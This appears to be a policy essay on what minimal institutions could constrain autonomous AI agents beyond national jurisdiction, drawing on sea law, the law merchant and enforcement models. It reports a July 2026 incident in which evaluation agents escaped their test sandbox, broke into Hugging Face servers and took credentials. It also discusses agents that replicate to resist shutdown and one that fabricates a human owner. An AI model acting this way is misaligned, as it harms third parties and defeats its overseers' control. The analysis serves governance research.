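# The least institution that could constrain autonomous AI beyond national jurisdiction: lessons from the sea, the gold fields, Antarctica and the internet

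## What it means for AI to operate beyond national jurisdiction

An area beyond national jurisdiction is a place where no state has territorial authority. Lawyers use the term mainly for the sea. The United Nations agreement on marine biodiversity, which entered into force in January 2026, defines it as "the high seas and the Area" (EUR-Lex). The Area is the seabed outside every country's continental shelf. Together, the high seas and the Area account for nearly two-thirds of the world's ocean and about 95% of its volume, according to a European Union document at the Austrian Parliament (2023). Outer space has a similar status. Under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, no state may appropriate any part of it by claim, use or occupation (UNOOSA).

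Law still applies on the high seas and in outer space. States keep jurisdiction over their ships and spacecraft, and to some extent over their citizens, wherever they are. But no single government can make rules for everyone there and send someone to enforce them.

AI agents are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions, such as running code or buying services, with little human direction. They raise a version of this problem in which geography matters less. A program can run in a data centre in Frankfurt without a German court being able to name anyone behind it. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, predicted that harmful AI systems will cross borders and that it may be impossible to link some of them to any jurisdiction. The question is what minimal institution, meaning the smallest set of shared rules, bodies and procedures that changes behaviour, could constrain AI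 that no state effectively controls. Sailors, gold miners, polar explorers and internet engineers all worked in places or activities where people held power before there was a government to control it, and their solutions are the main evidence available.

### Authority before rules

People can often take actions and make decisions that have effects before anyone has agreed how they should do so. This condition, authority before rules, comes in two forms that need different remedies.

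People sometimes start an activity before there are rules for it. The prospectors who reached California in 1848 could dig wherever they found gold, and no statute limited how much ground one person could hold. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) applies the political scientist Stephen Krasner's distinction between authority and control to AI. Authority is a mutually recognised right to engage in certain activities, while control can rest on force or technical means without any recognised right. An agent that holds the cryptographic keys to a wallet controls the money in it, whether or not the law recognises its right to it. Such an agent therefore has control before there are rules, and it may never gain authority.

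In other cases an official body comes first and its rules follow, perhaps much later. The International Seabed Authority, which governments created to administer deep-seabed mining, spent its first three decades without a finished code for commercial mining. Such a body has a recognised right to decide but few rules to guide its decisions. The first applicant may force a decision that then becomes the rule, which is a greater danger than someone acting without restraint.

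### Agents with a known principal

Most AI agents that act across borders have a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf they act and who can be held responsible. The law here is old and fairly clear, and courts hold the principal responsible. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a federal judge in Florida who in 2025 let a product-liability suit proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. The judge attributed no legal agency to the chatbot.

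Chesterman explains that customary international law also obliges a state to ensure that activities within its jurisdiction and control do not harm other states or areas beyond national control. Usually this requires only due diligence, which depends on the nature of the activity, the science of the time and the state's capabilities. If a state has taken due care and harm still crosses its border, it only has to notify those who may be affected. Chesterman concedes that notification may be inadequate and come too late when the risk is catastrophic. If a government agency runs the AI system, the state is responsible for what the system does, even where it goes beyond its intended protocols. If a private company runs it, the state is responsible only if it failed to guard against the harm.

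In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it did not intend to release. It had switched off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, agents running on these models left their isolated test environment on 8 July and reached the public internet. They were looking for material that would help them solve the test tasks.

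Between 11 and 13 July the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, which host AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used someone's account at another service, which OpenAI does not name, and broke into a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal. The agents could also read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

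Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the breach had touched its data. OpenAI's staff began to trace the activity to their own models only after a monitoring alert on 19 July. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own clean-up. OpenAI stopped the evaluation and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all workloads on that family of research models. On 25 July it halted training and use of the model at issue and everything derived from it. Staff found and stopped one more version from that family on 29 July.

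This is largely OpenAI's own account, although the company engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. The account is unflattering to OpenAI, since it shows that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June and the staff on call concluded that the test could continue. After the agents' exit on 8 July, the two companies took twelve days to connect their investigations. That is slow for a case in which a single principal owned the machines and cooperated once it knew. Ordinary legal proceedings followed. Axios reported that the Alabama attorney general's office had subpoenaed OpenAI and that other state attorneys general had asked the company to preserve documents.

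The policy writer Dean Ball, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls these agents rogue but not sovereign, and the distinction seems right. They acted without any human's knowledge or approval, but their weights, the numbers that make up a neural network, stayed on OpenAI's computers. The agents did not copy the weights elsewhere or try to obtain replacement computing power, and as a last resort someone could have unplugged the machines. Although the agents acted through several organisations' systems, they depended on OpenAI's to keep running, and they stopped when OpenAI withdrew the models.

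### Computers at sea and in orbit

Under present rules, AI hardware outside national territory generally remains subject to some state's law. A computer on a ship on the high seas falls under the law of the flag state, the state that registers the ship. Similarly, under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state on whose registry a space object appears "shall retain jurisdiction and control over such object" (text from the US Federal Aviation Administration's copy). Article VII makes three kinds of state liable for damage the object causes to other states and their people: the state that launches it, a state that procures the launch, and the state whose territory or facility is used for the launch. Chesterman notes that the Space Liability Convention of 1972 makes this liability absolute for damage on the Earth's surface, so the victim need not show that anyone was careless.

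Orbital data centres are close enough to launch for these rules to matter. SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026 to launch up to one million satellites for computing, according to a notice by the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026). The FCC granted permission in November. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) describes satellites 70 to 75 metres in size, flying between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up, under the name Starmind. The chipmaker Nvidia unveiled their computing platform on 1 December, according to *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026). The first launch with this system is planned for 2027, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Nvidia и SpaceX построят орбитальный дата-центр* (2026). It is still unclear whether the constellation will work at anything like the licensed scale.

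Szondy presents the plan as a way around the physical and regulatory limits on data centres on the ground. It probably avoids only local regulation, such as permits for land, water and power. As an American company, SpaceX still needed an American licence. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* lists restrictions on spectrum, safeguards against interference and deadlines for deployment among the conditions. These conditions concern radio and orbits and do not restrict what the computers may run. The licence is a small example of an official body making a large decision about AI infrastructure before there are any rules about the AI.

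A smaller project shows where Article VIII may fall short. *Europe and UAE plan $1 billion orbital data center* (Amir, 2026) describes a consortium based in France and funded with money from the United Arab Emirates. It plans 50 Earth-observation satellites that carry AI, with a store in orbit from which users pick an open-source model to run on the data. Each satellite will be registered to one state, but its financier, operator, user and model developer may all be in other states. Article VIII settles who has jurisdiction over the satellite, but it does not directly address a user in another country who runs a model on it. It is also doubtful that damage "by such object" covers a fraud that software on board commits over a network, since the phrase fits falling debris much better.

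The well-known early experiments with data centres at sea stayed near the coast. Microsoft's Project Natick kept a sealed container of servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, in British waters and under British law. No coastal state would have territorial jurisdiction over a data centre on a ship or platform on the high seas. But it would still need a flag, supplies and a data connection, and each of these would give some state power over it, as ground stations and launch sites do for satellites.

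### Ownerless agents

The hard case needs no exotic location. An ownerless agent pays for its own operation and has no person or company in control of it. Qu and colleagues call this a self-sovereign agent and list four properties that define one:

- Operational independence: it carries out tasks, including running programs and dealing with online services, without a human overseeing it in real time.
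- Resource autonomy: it acquires, manages and spends enough money or computing credit to keep itself going without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself on other infrastructure, so that no single actor can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools as its surroundings change.

The paper arranges these in levels. At level 1 an agent acts on its own but a sponsor pays its bills, and revoking its credentials stops it. At level 2 the agent's expected revenue covers its operating cost, E[R] ≥ C, where C includes running the model, tools, cloud rental, transaction fees and failed attempts. It still runs on one host, the provider of its computing power, which can switch it off. At level 3 it spreads copies over many hosts, and the lineage survives as long as new copies come online faster than others remove them. A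 level 4 agent also rewrites its own methods when platforms change their defences. The conditions for levels 2 and 3 imply that an institution could constrain these agents without catching every copy, either by keeping removals ahead of replication for long enough or by keeping the agents' costs above their income.

The July incident falls well short on this scale. OpenAI's agents operated with considerable independence and adapted somewhat, but OpenAI paid for everything and could stop them.

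Qu and colleagues, writing in April 2026, knew of no full example. They pointed to weak evidence that agents can support themselves financially over long periods, to small errors that build up over long tasks, and to self-modification that breaks working features. They also cited a 2.5% success rate on complete freelance projects, but that figure comes from a 2025 benchmark and is too old to be a good guide to the models of late 2026. Ball, writing after the July incident, thinks the best current systems may already have the necessary capabilities. The incident gives that view some support, since the agents found credentials and computing resources that nobody had given them. It offers no evidence about whether an agent can cover its own costs for months, honestly or dishonestly.

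Partial examples already exist. The best documented is Spore.fun, which dates from 2024. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes agents there that hold their own wallets and social-media accounts, issue crypto tokens to fund themselves and produce successor agents. Some lineages survived under market pressure, others went extinct, and descendants came to behave differently from one another. The agents run inside trusted execution environments, sections of a processor sealed off so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what happens there. As a result, Hu and Rong write, even the person who deploys such an agent cannot control or terminate it alone. Spore.fun remains a partial case because most agents of this type depend on one source of income, usually the sale of joke cryptocurrencies, and Qu and colleagues judge that a change in platform policy could ruin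 them.

An agent can become ownerless in several ways. Someone may release it on purpose, and Ball reports meeting people, some with considerable resources, who say they intend to. It may escape during testing. Hu and Fangting add that the principal may die, lose the keys, or belong to an online collective whose members drift away, which seems at least as likely. The blockchain doesn't record the change, and the agent goes on trading. If its money runs out, it freezes, but anyone can restart it, perhaps decades later, by topping up the wallet.

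In one sense, plenty of law reaches such an agent. Every host on land stands on some state's territory, and that state can order the machine switched off, even if nobody can see what is running inside it. But that order stops only one copy. The law cannot easily reach the agent as a whole, because legal systems assign responsibility to developers, deployers or operators, and there may be none whom a court can find or fairly blame for what a distant descendant of the original program did. Hu and Rong describe the result as diffused accountability, in which everyone from the designers to the token holders bears a little responsibility.

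Hu and Fangting compare ownerless AI agents to animals under the law. Owners are responsible for harm done by domestic animals, while nobody is responsible for harm done by wild ones. Feral animals don't fit neatly into either category, and legislatures deal with them by decree, protecting mustangs and exterminating feral pigs. Responsibility depends on the animal's legal category, not on how dangerous it is. AI law does not yet have a category for feral agents. Chesterman would prevent the situation from arising through a global requirement that the conduct of any AI system remain traceable to an entity present in at least one state. Ball would give agents, including ownerless ones, persistent identifiers. Qu and colleagues discuss a limited legal personality that would let courts sue an agent, fine it or require it to carry insurance, but they worry that people would use it to avoid blame.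 They prefer to make the agent's funds open to seizure and keep some liability on whoever materially enables or profits from the deployment.

A fake person could also defeat any scheme that depends on naming an owner. Hu and Fangting found this weakness by playing attacker and defender against a fictional standard that required every agent to have a human owner and an heir. In the last round, the agent met the requirement by assembling a fake human from purchased credentials and naming that person as heir, which let it inherit itself. The exercise is design fiction, so it shows only that the attack is conceivable, but each defence they tried led to a demand for stronger proof of who is human.

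### Hart's two kinds of rule, and seven functions

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart offered a way to analyze institutions by separating primary rules, which tell people what they must and must not do, from secondary rules, which are about the primary ones. A rule of recognition identifies which rules count. Rules of change let someone make new rules and repeal old ones. Rules of adjudication let someone decide whether a person has broken a rule. Hart thought that a small, close-knit community in a stable environment could get by on primary rules alone. In other conditions, he thought, people with only primary rules would be unsure what the rules were, unable to change them deliberately, and stuck in endless quarrels over breaches. AI developers, hosts and agents are neither close-knit nor in a stable environment.

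Hart also held that the international law of the day looked much like a simple regime of primary rules. Chesterman finds the debate over whether that disqualifies it as law largely sterile, and argues that international law's weakness is "a feature, not a bug", because stricter laws would have fewer adherents and more robust institutions would have fewer members. Chesterman also says that the UN's International Law Commission worked on the responsibility of states for half a century, and finished only by leaving aside what counts as a wrong and settling how to attribute wrongs and what follows from them. International lawyers call these last questions secondary too, though they use the word slightly differently from Hart. One case proves little, but it suggests that rivals may agree on procedure sooner than on conduct.

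Hart's scheme yields four of the functions an institution for AI might need: a rule of conduct, amendment, classification and dispute settlement. The first is Hart's primary rule, and the second is his rule of change. An agreed text can provide recognition. Adjudication becomes two functions because somebody has to classify an event as a violation well before any dispute reaches a judge. The staff who let OpenAI's test run on 27 June faced a question of classification, although there was no dispute. The AI cases above show why the other three functions, identity, detection and sanction, need separate entries, since Hart wrote about people, who have bodies and addresses and whose neighbours tend to notice what they do.

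| Function | Question it answers | OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | An ownerless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which agent is this, and who answers for it? | OpenAI, once the two companies compared credentials | Many copies and no principal |
| Rule of conduct | What must an agent not do? | Existing law, plus OpenAI's limits on the test | Existing law, with nobody to address |
| Classification of violations | Is this a breach, and how serious? | OpenAI's staff, who misjudged the June alert | No one has the task |
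| Detection | Who notices, and how soon? | Hugging Face, and OpenAI's monitoring after 11 days | Each host sees only its own machines |
| Sanction | What happens after a breach? | The owner shut the models down; state officials opened inquiries | Hosts can refuse service and others can freeze funds, one at a time |
| Dispute settlement | Who decides when the parties disagree? | US courts, if it comes to that | A court lacks a defendant |
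| Amendment | Who can change the rules, and how? | OpenAI for its own policies, legislatures for the law | Legislatures, each for its own territory |

One body need not perform all seven functions. Existing courts might settle disputes while a private registry handles identity, and a very small institution might leave some functions out. People have for long periods followed rules that nobody could enforce, although sanction looks like the most damaging function to omit.

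## How rules can hold without a central enforcer

An institution that cannot punish anyone may still lead others to do so. Customers can stop buying from a cheat, and hosts can refuse to run an agent, without an official ordering them to. Economists call this a collective sanction, a penalty that works because many parties apply it together. Two models of trade explain when collective sanctions deter cheating. Neither mentions AI, so applying them to AI agents is an inference.

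### A seller, two buyers and a body that only classifies

In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) imagine one seller who trades repeatedly with two buyers, A and B. The buyers pay in advance, and the seller can sometimes save money by skimping on a delivery. Neither buyer cares what happens to the other, and no court or police force can penalise the seller. A buyer can punish the seller only by not buying for a while.

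Everyone can see what the seller delivered, but they may disagree about whether it was cheating. A delivery two days late might ruin one buyer and make no difference to another. Each buyer judges by what the authors call an idiosyncratic logic, a private way of reasoning that others cannot reproduce with reasonable effort. So B cannot tell whether the seller has wronged A, and the seller cannot predict which acts will set off a boycott.

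The institution's only role is to supply a "common logic", a public method for classifying deliveries as wrongful or not. Hadfield and Weingast's examples include the English common law, village elders and the Archbishop of Hamburg. After a bad delivery, buyer A stops buying and announces the rules under which the delivery was wrongful. If those rules suit buyer B well enough, B joins the boycott in the next period. Once the seller has seen both buyers boycott together, it expects them to do so again and avoids whatever the rules class as wrongful. Hadfield and Weingast list gold-rush California among the places where this kind of order apparently held.

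A made-up example shows why B matters. Suppose the seller earns 10 per period from each buyer and values money due next period at 0.8 of its worth today. Future income from one buyer is then worth 10 × 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 40 today. If cheating A once brings in 60, the seller will cheat even though A will leave. If B leaves too, the seller loses 80, which is more than it gains by cheating. A is therefore safe only if B is also ready to leave, even though B has lost nothing.

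The buyers in this example leave for good. In Hadfield and Weingast's model the boycott lasts one period, which costs the buyers less but also deters less. If P is the price, c the cost of a proper delivery and δ the discount factor (0.8 above), a seller who skimps saves c and loses δ(P − c) for each buyer who boycotts. The authors study the range in which one boycotter is too few and two are enough:

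δ(P − c) < c < 2δ(P − c)

A seller earning 10 from each buyer would lose 8 or 16. A one-period joint boycott would therefore deter a fraud that saves 10, but not one that brings in 60.

The buyers need a reason to join a boycott, since in this model they would rather buy from an occasional cheat than not buy at all. Say the goods are worth 30 to B and cost 20, and the seller has a chance to cheat B in one period out of five. Buying then brings B an average of 0.8 × 30 − 20 = 4 per period, which B gives up by boycotting once. Ending all cheating would gain B 6 per period, or 24 over the whole future. But the common rules will cover only some of the acts that B considers cheating. If they cover a share r of those acts, B gains by joining when 24r is greater than 4, so B will join even if the rules cover only a little over a sixth of them.

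Going first is harder because A has to boycott for two periods without knowing whether B will follow. With the same numbers, A needs the rules to match in at least 37.5% of cases if B is certain to join, and in at least 75% if B has an even chance of joining. An institution could therefore help a good deal just by making it easier to predict that others will follow.

### Why the punishers need something like law

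Suppose the scheme is running and the seller cheats A again. B could leave A to boycott alone. Game theorists often solve this problem by having the group punish anyone who fails to punish, then anyone who fails to punish that person, and so on. Hadfield and Weingast reject this solution because it is hard to find a reason for such behaviour other than that the equilibrium requires it. Only B knows whether the common rules still suit B, so in their model B boycotts to signal that they do. If B keeps buying, A and the seller conclude that the rules no longer suit B. A then stops boycotting on B's behalf, and the seller goes back to cheating both of them.

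On this account, law needs several features that philosophers usually defend on other grounds. The rules must be general, since B will not support a body that recognises only wrongs against A. They also work better in abstract terms, because whoever writes them cannot know each buyer's circumstances. They must be stable too, because a boycott today helps a buyer only by deterring later wrongs, and a buyer who expects different rules next year has no reason to join.

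Public reasoning matters because the buyers and the seller have to reach the same answer about an act nobody has ruled on yet, and a list of past verdicts would not be enough. The process must also be open, so that a buyer with unusual needs can get the rules to take account of them. Finally, there must be a single final answer, because if two bodies gave conflicting rulings and B kept buying, A could not tell whether B had abandoned the scheme or was following the other ruling.

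The authors point out a limit to this generality. If A and B belong to an elite and can deter the seller without anyone else's help, the rules need not protect a third buyer who is a peasant. The same would presumably be true of AI. If a few large hosts and payment companies could cut off an agent by themselves, they would have reason to agree on rules that protect hosts and payment companies, but much less reason to cover people whose help they did not need.

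The model shows that such an order can exist but does not explain how one begins. Hadfield and Weingast say in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) that they do not yet know how to build legal order where it is missing. The model also leaves out buyers who threaten a boycott to extort money from an honest seller. The arrangement may also work less well with more participants. Each of the model's two buyers is indispensable, but one host among thousands could keep serving a banned agent without anyone concluding that the scheme had collapsed.

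### The judge who kept records

In Hadfield and Weingast's model, everyone sees the act but people disagree about how to classify it. An older model, of the law merchant in medieval Europe, deals with the opposite problem, in which everyone agrees on what cheating is but only the two people in the deal know whether it happened. According to Masten and Prufer (2014), the law merchant is commonly described as a system of customary trading rules that arose spontaneously, with private judges who knew the business.

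Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, treat each deal as a prisoner's dilemma. Two honest traders earn 1 each, and two cheats earn nothing. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1, while the partner makes a loss. No two traders meet twice, and a trader knows nothing about a new partner's past. Under these conditions everyone always cheats. If everyone knew what everyone else had done, honesty could survive even among strangers, because a cheat's next partner would retaliate. But keeping a large community fully informed would cost far too much.

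A judge who cannot use force is a cheaper substitute. Before a deal, each trader can ask the judge whether the other has an unpaid judgment. After the deal, a victim can bring a case, and the judge awards damages against a cheat. If the cheat refuses to pay, the judge records the unpaid judgment, and no one who checks will then trade honestly with the cheat.

| Party | What it pays or gives up | Why |
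|---|---|---|
| Every trader | A fee, Q, to query the judge before each deal | Traders who have not asked cannot bring a case, and their partners cheat them |
| The victim | A cost, C, to bring the case | The award, J, is at least as large as C |
| The cheat | The award, at a total cost f(J) that includes losses in transferring assets | Refusing ends all future honest trade |
| The judge | Bribes he could have extorted | His income comes from queries, and traders stop asking if he demands bribes |

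The scheme holds if the award is large enough to cancel the gain from cheating and cover the victim's costs, but not so large that the cheat would rather give up trading than pay it. Formally, the condition is (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max(α − 1, f(C)), where the first term is the value of future honest trade to a trader.

The most extreme example shows how much friction the scheme can tolerate. The query uses up a third of the profit from an honest deal, bringing a case costs 3, and half of any assets handed over are lost on the way. Cheating brings in 7 instead of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, future trade is worth two-thirds × 9 = 6. A judgment that costs the cheat 6 removes the whole gain from cheating and gives the victim 3, exactly the cost of the case, so honest trade is just sustainable. Because nobody cheats while the scheme holds, the traders pay only for queries.

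Milgrom and colleagues' design lets traders take a dispute to the judge only if they checked the other trader's record beforehand. This rule is clever because it gives traders a reason of their own to check. Without it, they would be tempted to skip the check, since it mostly benefits other people. Something similar might work for AI if a host that took on an agent without checking its record lost any claim to compensation for damage the agent caused.

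A dishonest judge could threaten to report an honest trader as a debtor unless the trader pays him. The paper finds an equilibrium in which the trader refuses, expecting that one payment would lead to endless demands, and the judge loses only a fee. This takes slightly more patience than the basic scheme. By the paper's formula, the discount factor in the extreme example would have to rise from 0.9 to about 0.91. The paper does not solve the case it considers hardest, in which a cheat pays the judge to hide an unpaid judgment. Anyone who kept a record of misbehaving AI agents would face the same temptation, with much more money involved.

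### Four conditions for a collective sanction

Both models depend on repeated dealings. For the seller who can gain 60 by cheating, the threat of losing both buyers works only if the discount factor is above 0.75. A less patient seller will cheat. The threat of losing future dealings could deter an AI agent that needs to rent computing power every month, but not one that plans a single large theft and no further activity.

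The wrongdoer must also have a lasting identity. The loss of 80 assumes that buyers recognise the seller next time. If the seller can return under a new name and win the same customers at once, it loses nothing from the boycott, and the judge's record is attached to a name it no longer uses. This is probably the most doubtful condition for AI, since software can copy itself and move.

The punishers need shared knowledge that an act took place and that it counts as a violation. In Milgrom and colleagues' model, a judge establishes that the act took place, and everyone is assumed to agree that it is a violation. Hadfield and Weingast's model assumes that the act is known and provides a way to classify it. An institution for AI would have to do both. In the case of OpenAI's June alert, the act was detected but misclassified.

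Finally, bystanders need a reason to join in. Suppose A is sure to leave the cheating seller and B leaves with probability q. The seller's expected loss is 40 + 40q, which exceeds 60 only if B is more likely than not to leave. In one model, B acts to preserve rules that also protect B. In the other, B acts because a trader who deals honestly with a known cheat gets cheated. Hosts have a weaker motive, because a host that turns away a paying agent loses the fee, perhaps to a competitor, and may be protecting people it has never dealt with.

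### Whether the law merchant existed

Milgrom and colleagues' main example was the Champagne fairs, a yearly cycle of six fairs in four towns east of Paris that dominated European trade for much of the thirteenth century. Historians have strongly criticized this example. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, concluded from the historical evidence that the fairs had no private judges. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts and had also appointed fair-wardens by the 1170s. By the 1260s the wardens could confiscate goods, fine people and imprison them. Town and church courts competed with the wardens for cases, and foreign merchants chose to use these courts.

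The fairs' success also seems to have depended on how their rulers behaved. The French crown took over Champagne in 1285, and in January 1297 its officials arrested the Flemish merchants at one of the fairs and sold their goods. Tax revenue from the five best-documented fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9.

Other historians doubt the law merchant as a whole. Kadens (2015) argues in *The Medieval Law Merchant* that merchants had little need for a law of their own, because local governments protected their rights. Kadens adds that the phrase "law merchant" was English and referred mostly to court procedure. An earlier article, *Order within Law, Variety within Custom* (Kadens 2004), had argued that merchants did have customs, but that these worked within a framework of police power and might have failed without it. Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval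 Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, separates the claims that the law was universal, that it was independent of other legal orders and that it grew out of custom. Dyble reports that archival research has found virtually no evidence of a universal customary law.

The private-enforcement account still has defenders. *One More Time With Feeling*, a paper published by the Mercatus Center, a pro-market research institute, rejects the common objection that private arbitration always relies on the threat of state enforcement. Milgrom and colleagues had been cautious from the start. They called their model a stylization, set in no particular place or time, and claimed only that some institutions make reputation work better by spreading information. They also acknowledged that the judge might be a local official and that the fairs locked up cheats who were caught there.

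The historians seem clearly right about Champagne, so the claim that trade flourished there without state enforcement should be dropped, though the mathematics does not depend on it. The critics' own account also includes part of the mechanism. Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that debtors paid because the courts could compel anyone who was present, and anyone who stayed away lost access to the best market in Europe. Exclusion therefore helped make debtors pay, but it was backed by a court and a jail. The fairs are evidence that exclusion can extend the reach of an authority that already has force, but they provide little evidence about exclusion alone.

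After about 1260 the wardens went further in pursuing debtors who had left Champagne. They wrote to the authorities wherever the debtor was and asked them to make him pay. After at least three letters they could threaten to ban that place's merchants from the fairs. The results were mixed. Florence once replied that it was too busy to deal with an unpaid debt. But creditors kept paying for the procedure, so they must have expected something from it. In 1299–1300 the wardens asked the mayor of London to arrest a Florentine who owed 1,600 livres. The mayor heard the man's side and decided there was no debt. The wardens then threatened to ban London's merchants rather than Florence's, because London's authorities had refused to act.

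## First view: give every agent a responsible state, as every ship has a flag

Lawyers who think existing law can deal with AI agents would have every agent belong to one state, and one person or company within that state's reach pay for any harm the agent did. National courts and police would enforce this, much as the wardens of Champagne relied on local authorities to pursue absent debtors, so no new international body would be needed. Ships have long operated under a similar rule, with mixed results.

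### The case for relying on existing law

Much of the necessary law already exists. An article on Just Security, a website on law and security policy, points out that the International Court of Justice applies the ban on the use of force to all weapons, whatever their technology. It argues that most international rules are general enough to cover new inventions, through what lawyers call evolutionary interpretation. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, written at the non-profit Partnership on AI, takes the same approach to agents, arguing that states' duty to prevent cross-border harm also protects companies and individuals abroad, whether an agent malfunctioned or somebody misused it.

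Domestic law determines who is liable when an agent causes harm. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, finds that AI largely fits traditional tort law, the law of compensation for harm. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Herbosch sees special difficulties only with complex systems and systems that benefit third parties, and recommends targeted refinements. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops people who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously.

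*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register that ties each agent to an identified legal person and to the documents that define what the agent may do. It also describes a tiered scheme by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration would also record its function, its responsible deployer, the data it may use and its degree of autonomy, and would offer legal protections to encourage deployers to sign up. A register need not be expensive. *How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests that American states could extend the registries they already run for companies, though it expects agents' global reach to eventually require international coordination.

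If every agent had such an entry, the register would deal with identity. Courts would classify violations, settle disputes and order sanctions, and legislatures would write and amend the rules of conduct. Of the seven functions, only detection would need much that is new. Rival governments could join if they agreed only that each agent needs one responsible state, which is a large advantage over any plan that starts with a treaty conference.

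However, the lawyers who start from existing law mostly think it needs improvement. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) sees essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct.

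Srinivasan (2026) looks at harm done by several companies' agents working together when no human authorised the combination. AB 316 rules out blaming the AI but does not specify how a court should divide liability. Srinivasan lists some options: a court could hold each developer liable for all the harm, hold each liable only for its share of the fault, or presume that the developer of the agent directing the others is mainly responsible. None of these works without identity standards, because even a perfect log of an agent's actions does not show which party is behind it.

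Legislatures could fill most of these gaps one country at a time, but international law can do less where a country chooses not to. The Partnership on AI's article concedes that states usually answer only for foreseeable harm, and that enforcement ultimately depends on domestic legal systems. The view therefore assumes that the responsible state will take its responsibility seriously, an assumption that shipping has tested.

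### From the port court to the flag

Sea law began in port, before the flag rule existed. The Rolls of Oléron, named after an island off the west coast of France, were a collection of judgments on common disputes from voyages. They were connected with the wine trade to England and Flanders and were probably written down in the thirteenth century. If a storm forced the master to throw cargo overboard against the merchants' wishes, for example, he and a third of his crew had to swear in port that they had done it to save the ship and the people aboard. Their oath served as evidence because nobody ashore had seen the storm.

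Courts in the ports where ships landed applied rules like these, and had to work quickly. The medieval custom book of Ipswich provided for hearing the cases of passing sailors "from tide to tide". Such a court did not need a register of ships, because the ship, its cargo and its crew were all in the harbour, and the court could hold any of them until someone paid.

Copies of the Rolls spread widely, but ports with the same text did not necessarily apply it in the same way. In *Of Laws of Ships and Shipmen*, the historian Edda Frankot (2012) compared legal practice in five northern European towns and found no common maritime law. Her finding fits the doubts about a universal law merchant. Each port had authority over whoever arrived there, and that was enough for trade to continue.

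A port court can do little about a ship that stays at sea. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the flag state jurisdiction over such a ship, much as the state of registry has jurisdiction over a satellite. Article 91 lets every state set its own conditions for registering ships but requires a "genuine link between the State and the ship." Under Article 92, a ship sails under one flag only, and on the high seas it is subject, with few exceptions, to that state's jurisdiction alone. A ship that uses two or more flags as convenient may be treated as having none.

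Article 94 lists what the flag state must do in return. The state must keep a register, make sure that qualified surveyors examine its ships and qualified officers run them, and hold an inquiry after a serious accident on the high seas. Another government with clear grounds to think that a flag state is neglecting these duties may report the facts to that state. The flag state must then investigate and, "if appropriate", act, but the article provides no further remedy.

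A single entry in a register settles which law governs a ship anywhere on the ocean, and even states that agree on little else accept this arrangement. But it gives the flag state sole authority over the ship, and its owner chooses which state that is.

### Flags for sale

States let foreign owners fly their flags long before the Convention. Around 1900, France let dhow owners from Oman fly the French flag, which protected them from British patrols searching for slaves. Britain objected, and an arbitral tribunal in The Hague held in 1905 that every sovereign may generally decide who flies its flag, although France had accepted some limits by treaty. In 1922, American owners moved two passenger liners to Panama's register to serve alcohol on board during Prohibition. Liberia opened its registry to foreign owners in 1948, and a private company in Virginia now runs it.

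Open registries accept foreign owners, often with light supervision, and have become the normal way to register a large ship. According to figures from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together hold well over two-fifths of the world's merchant tonnage. Owners get lower taxes and a free choice of crew, and the registry gets fees. If a ship runs aground and spills oil, it usually pollutes the coast of a country other than the one that registered it.

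The genuine link requirement was meant to prevent this, but nobody has made it effective. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ruled on Guinea's arrest of the *Saiga*, a tanker flying the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. Guinea argued that it need not recognise the ship's nationality because there was no genuine link. The tribunal held that the requirement exists to help flag states carry out their duties, and does not give other states grounds to challenge a registration. A 1986 UN convention would have made the link more concrete by requiring the flag state's nationals to have a share in owning or crewing its ships, but too few states ratified it for it to enter into force.

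The monopoly can also protect a ship from the state it has harmed. On 25 December 2024 the tanker *Eagle S*, carrying Russian oil products under the flag of the Cook Islands, dragged its anchor across the Gulf of Finland and damaged a power cable and several telecommunications cables. Finland seized the ship and prosecuted three officers. In October 2025 the Helsinki District Court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, because the damage had happened outside Finland's territorial waters. The court held that, under Article 97 of the Convention, only the Cook Islands or the officers' own countries, Georgia and India, could prosecute.

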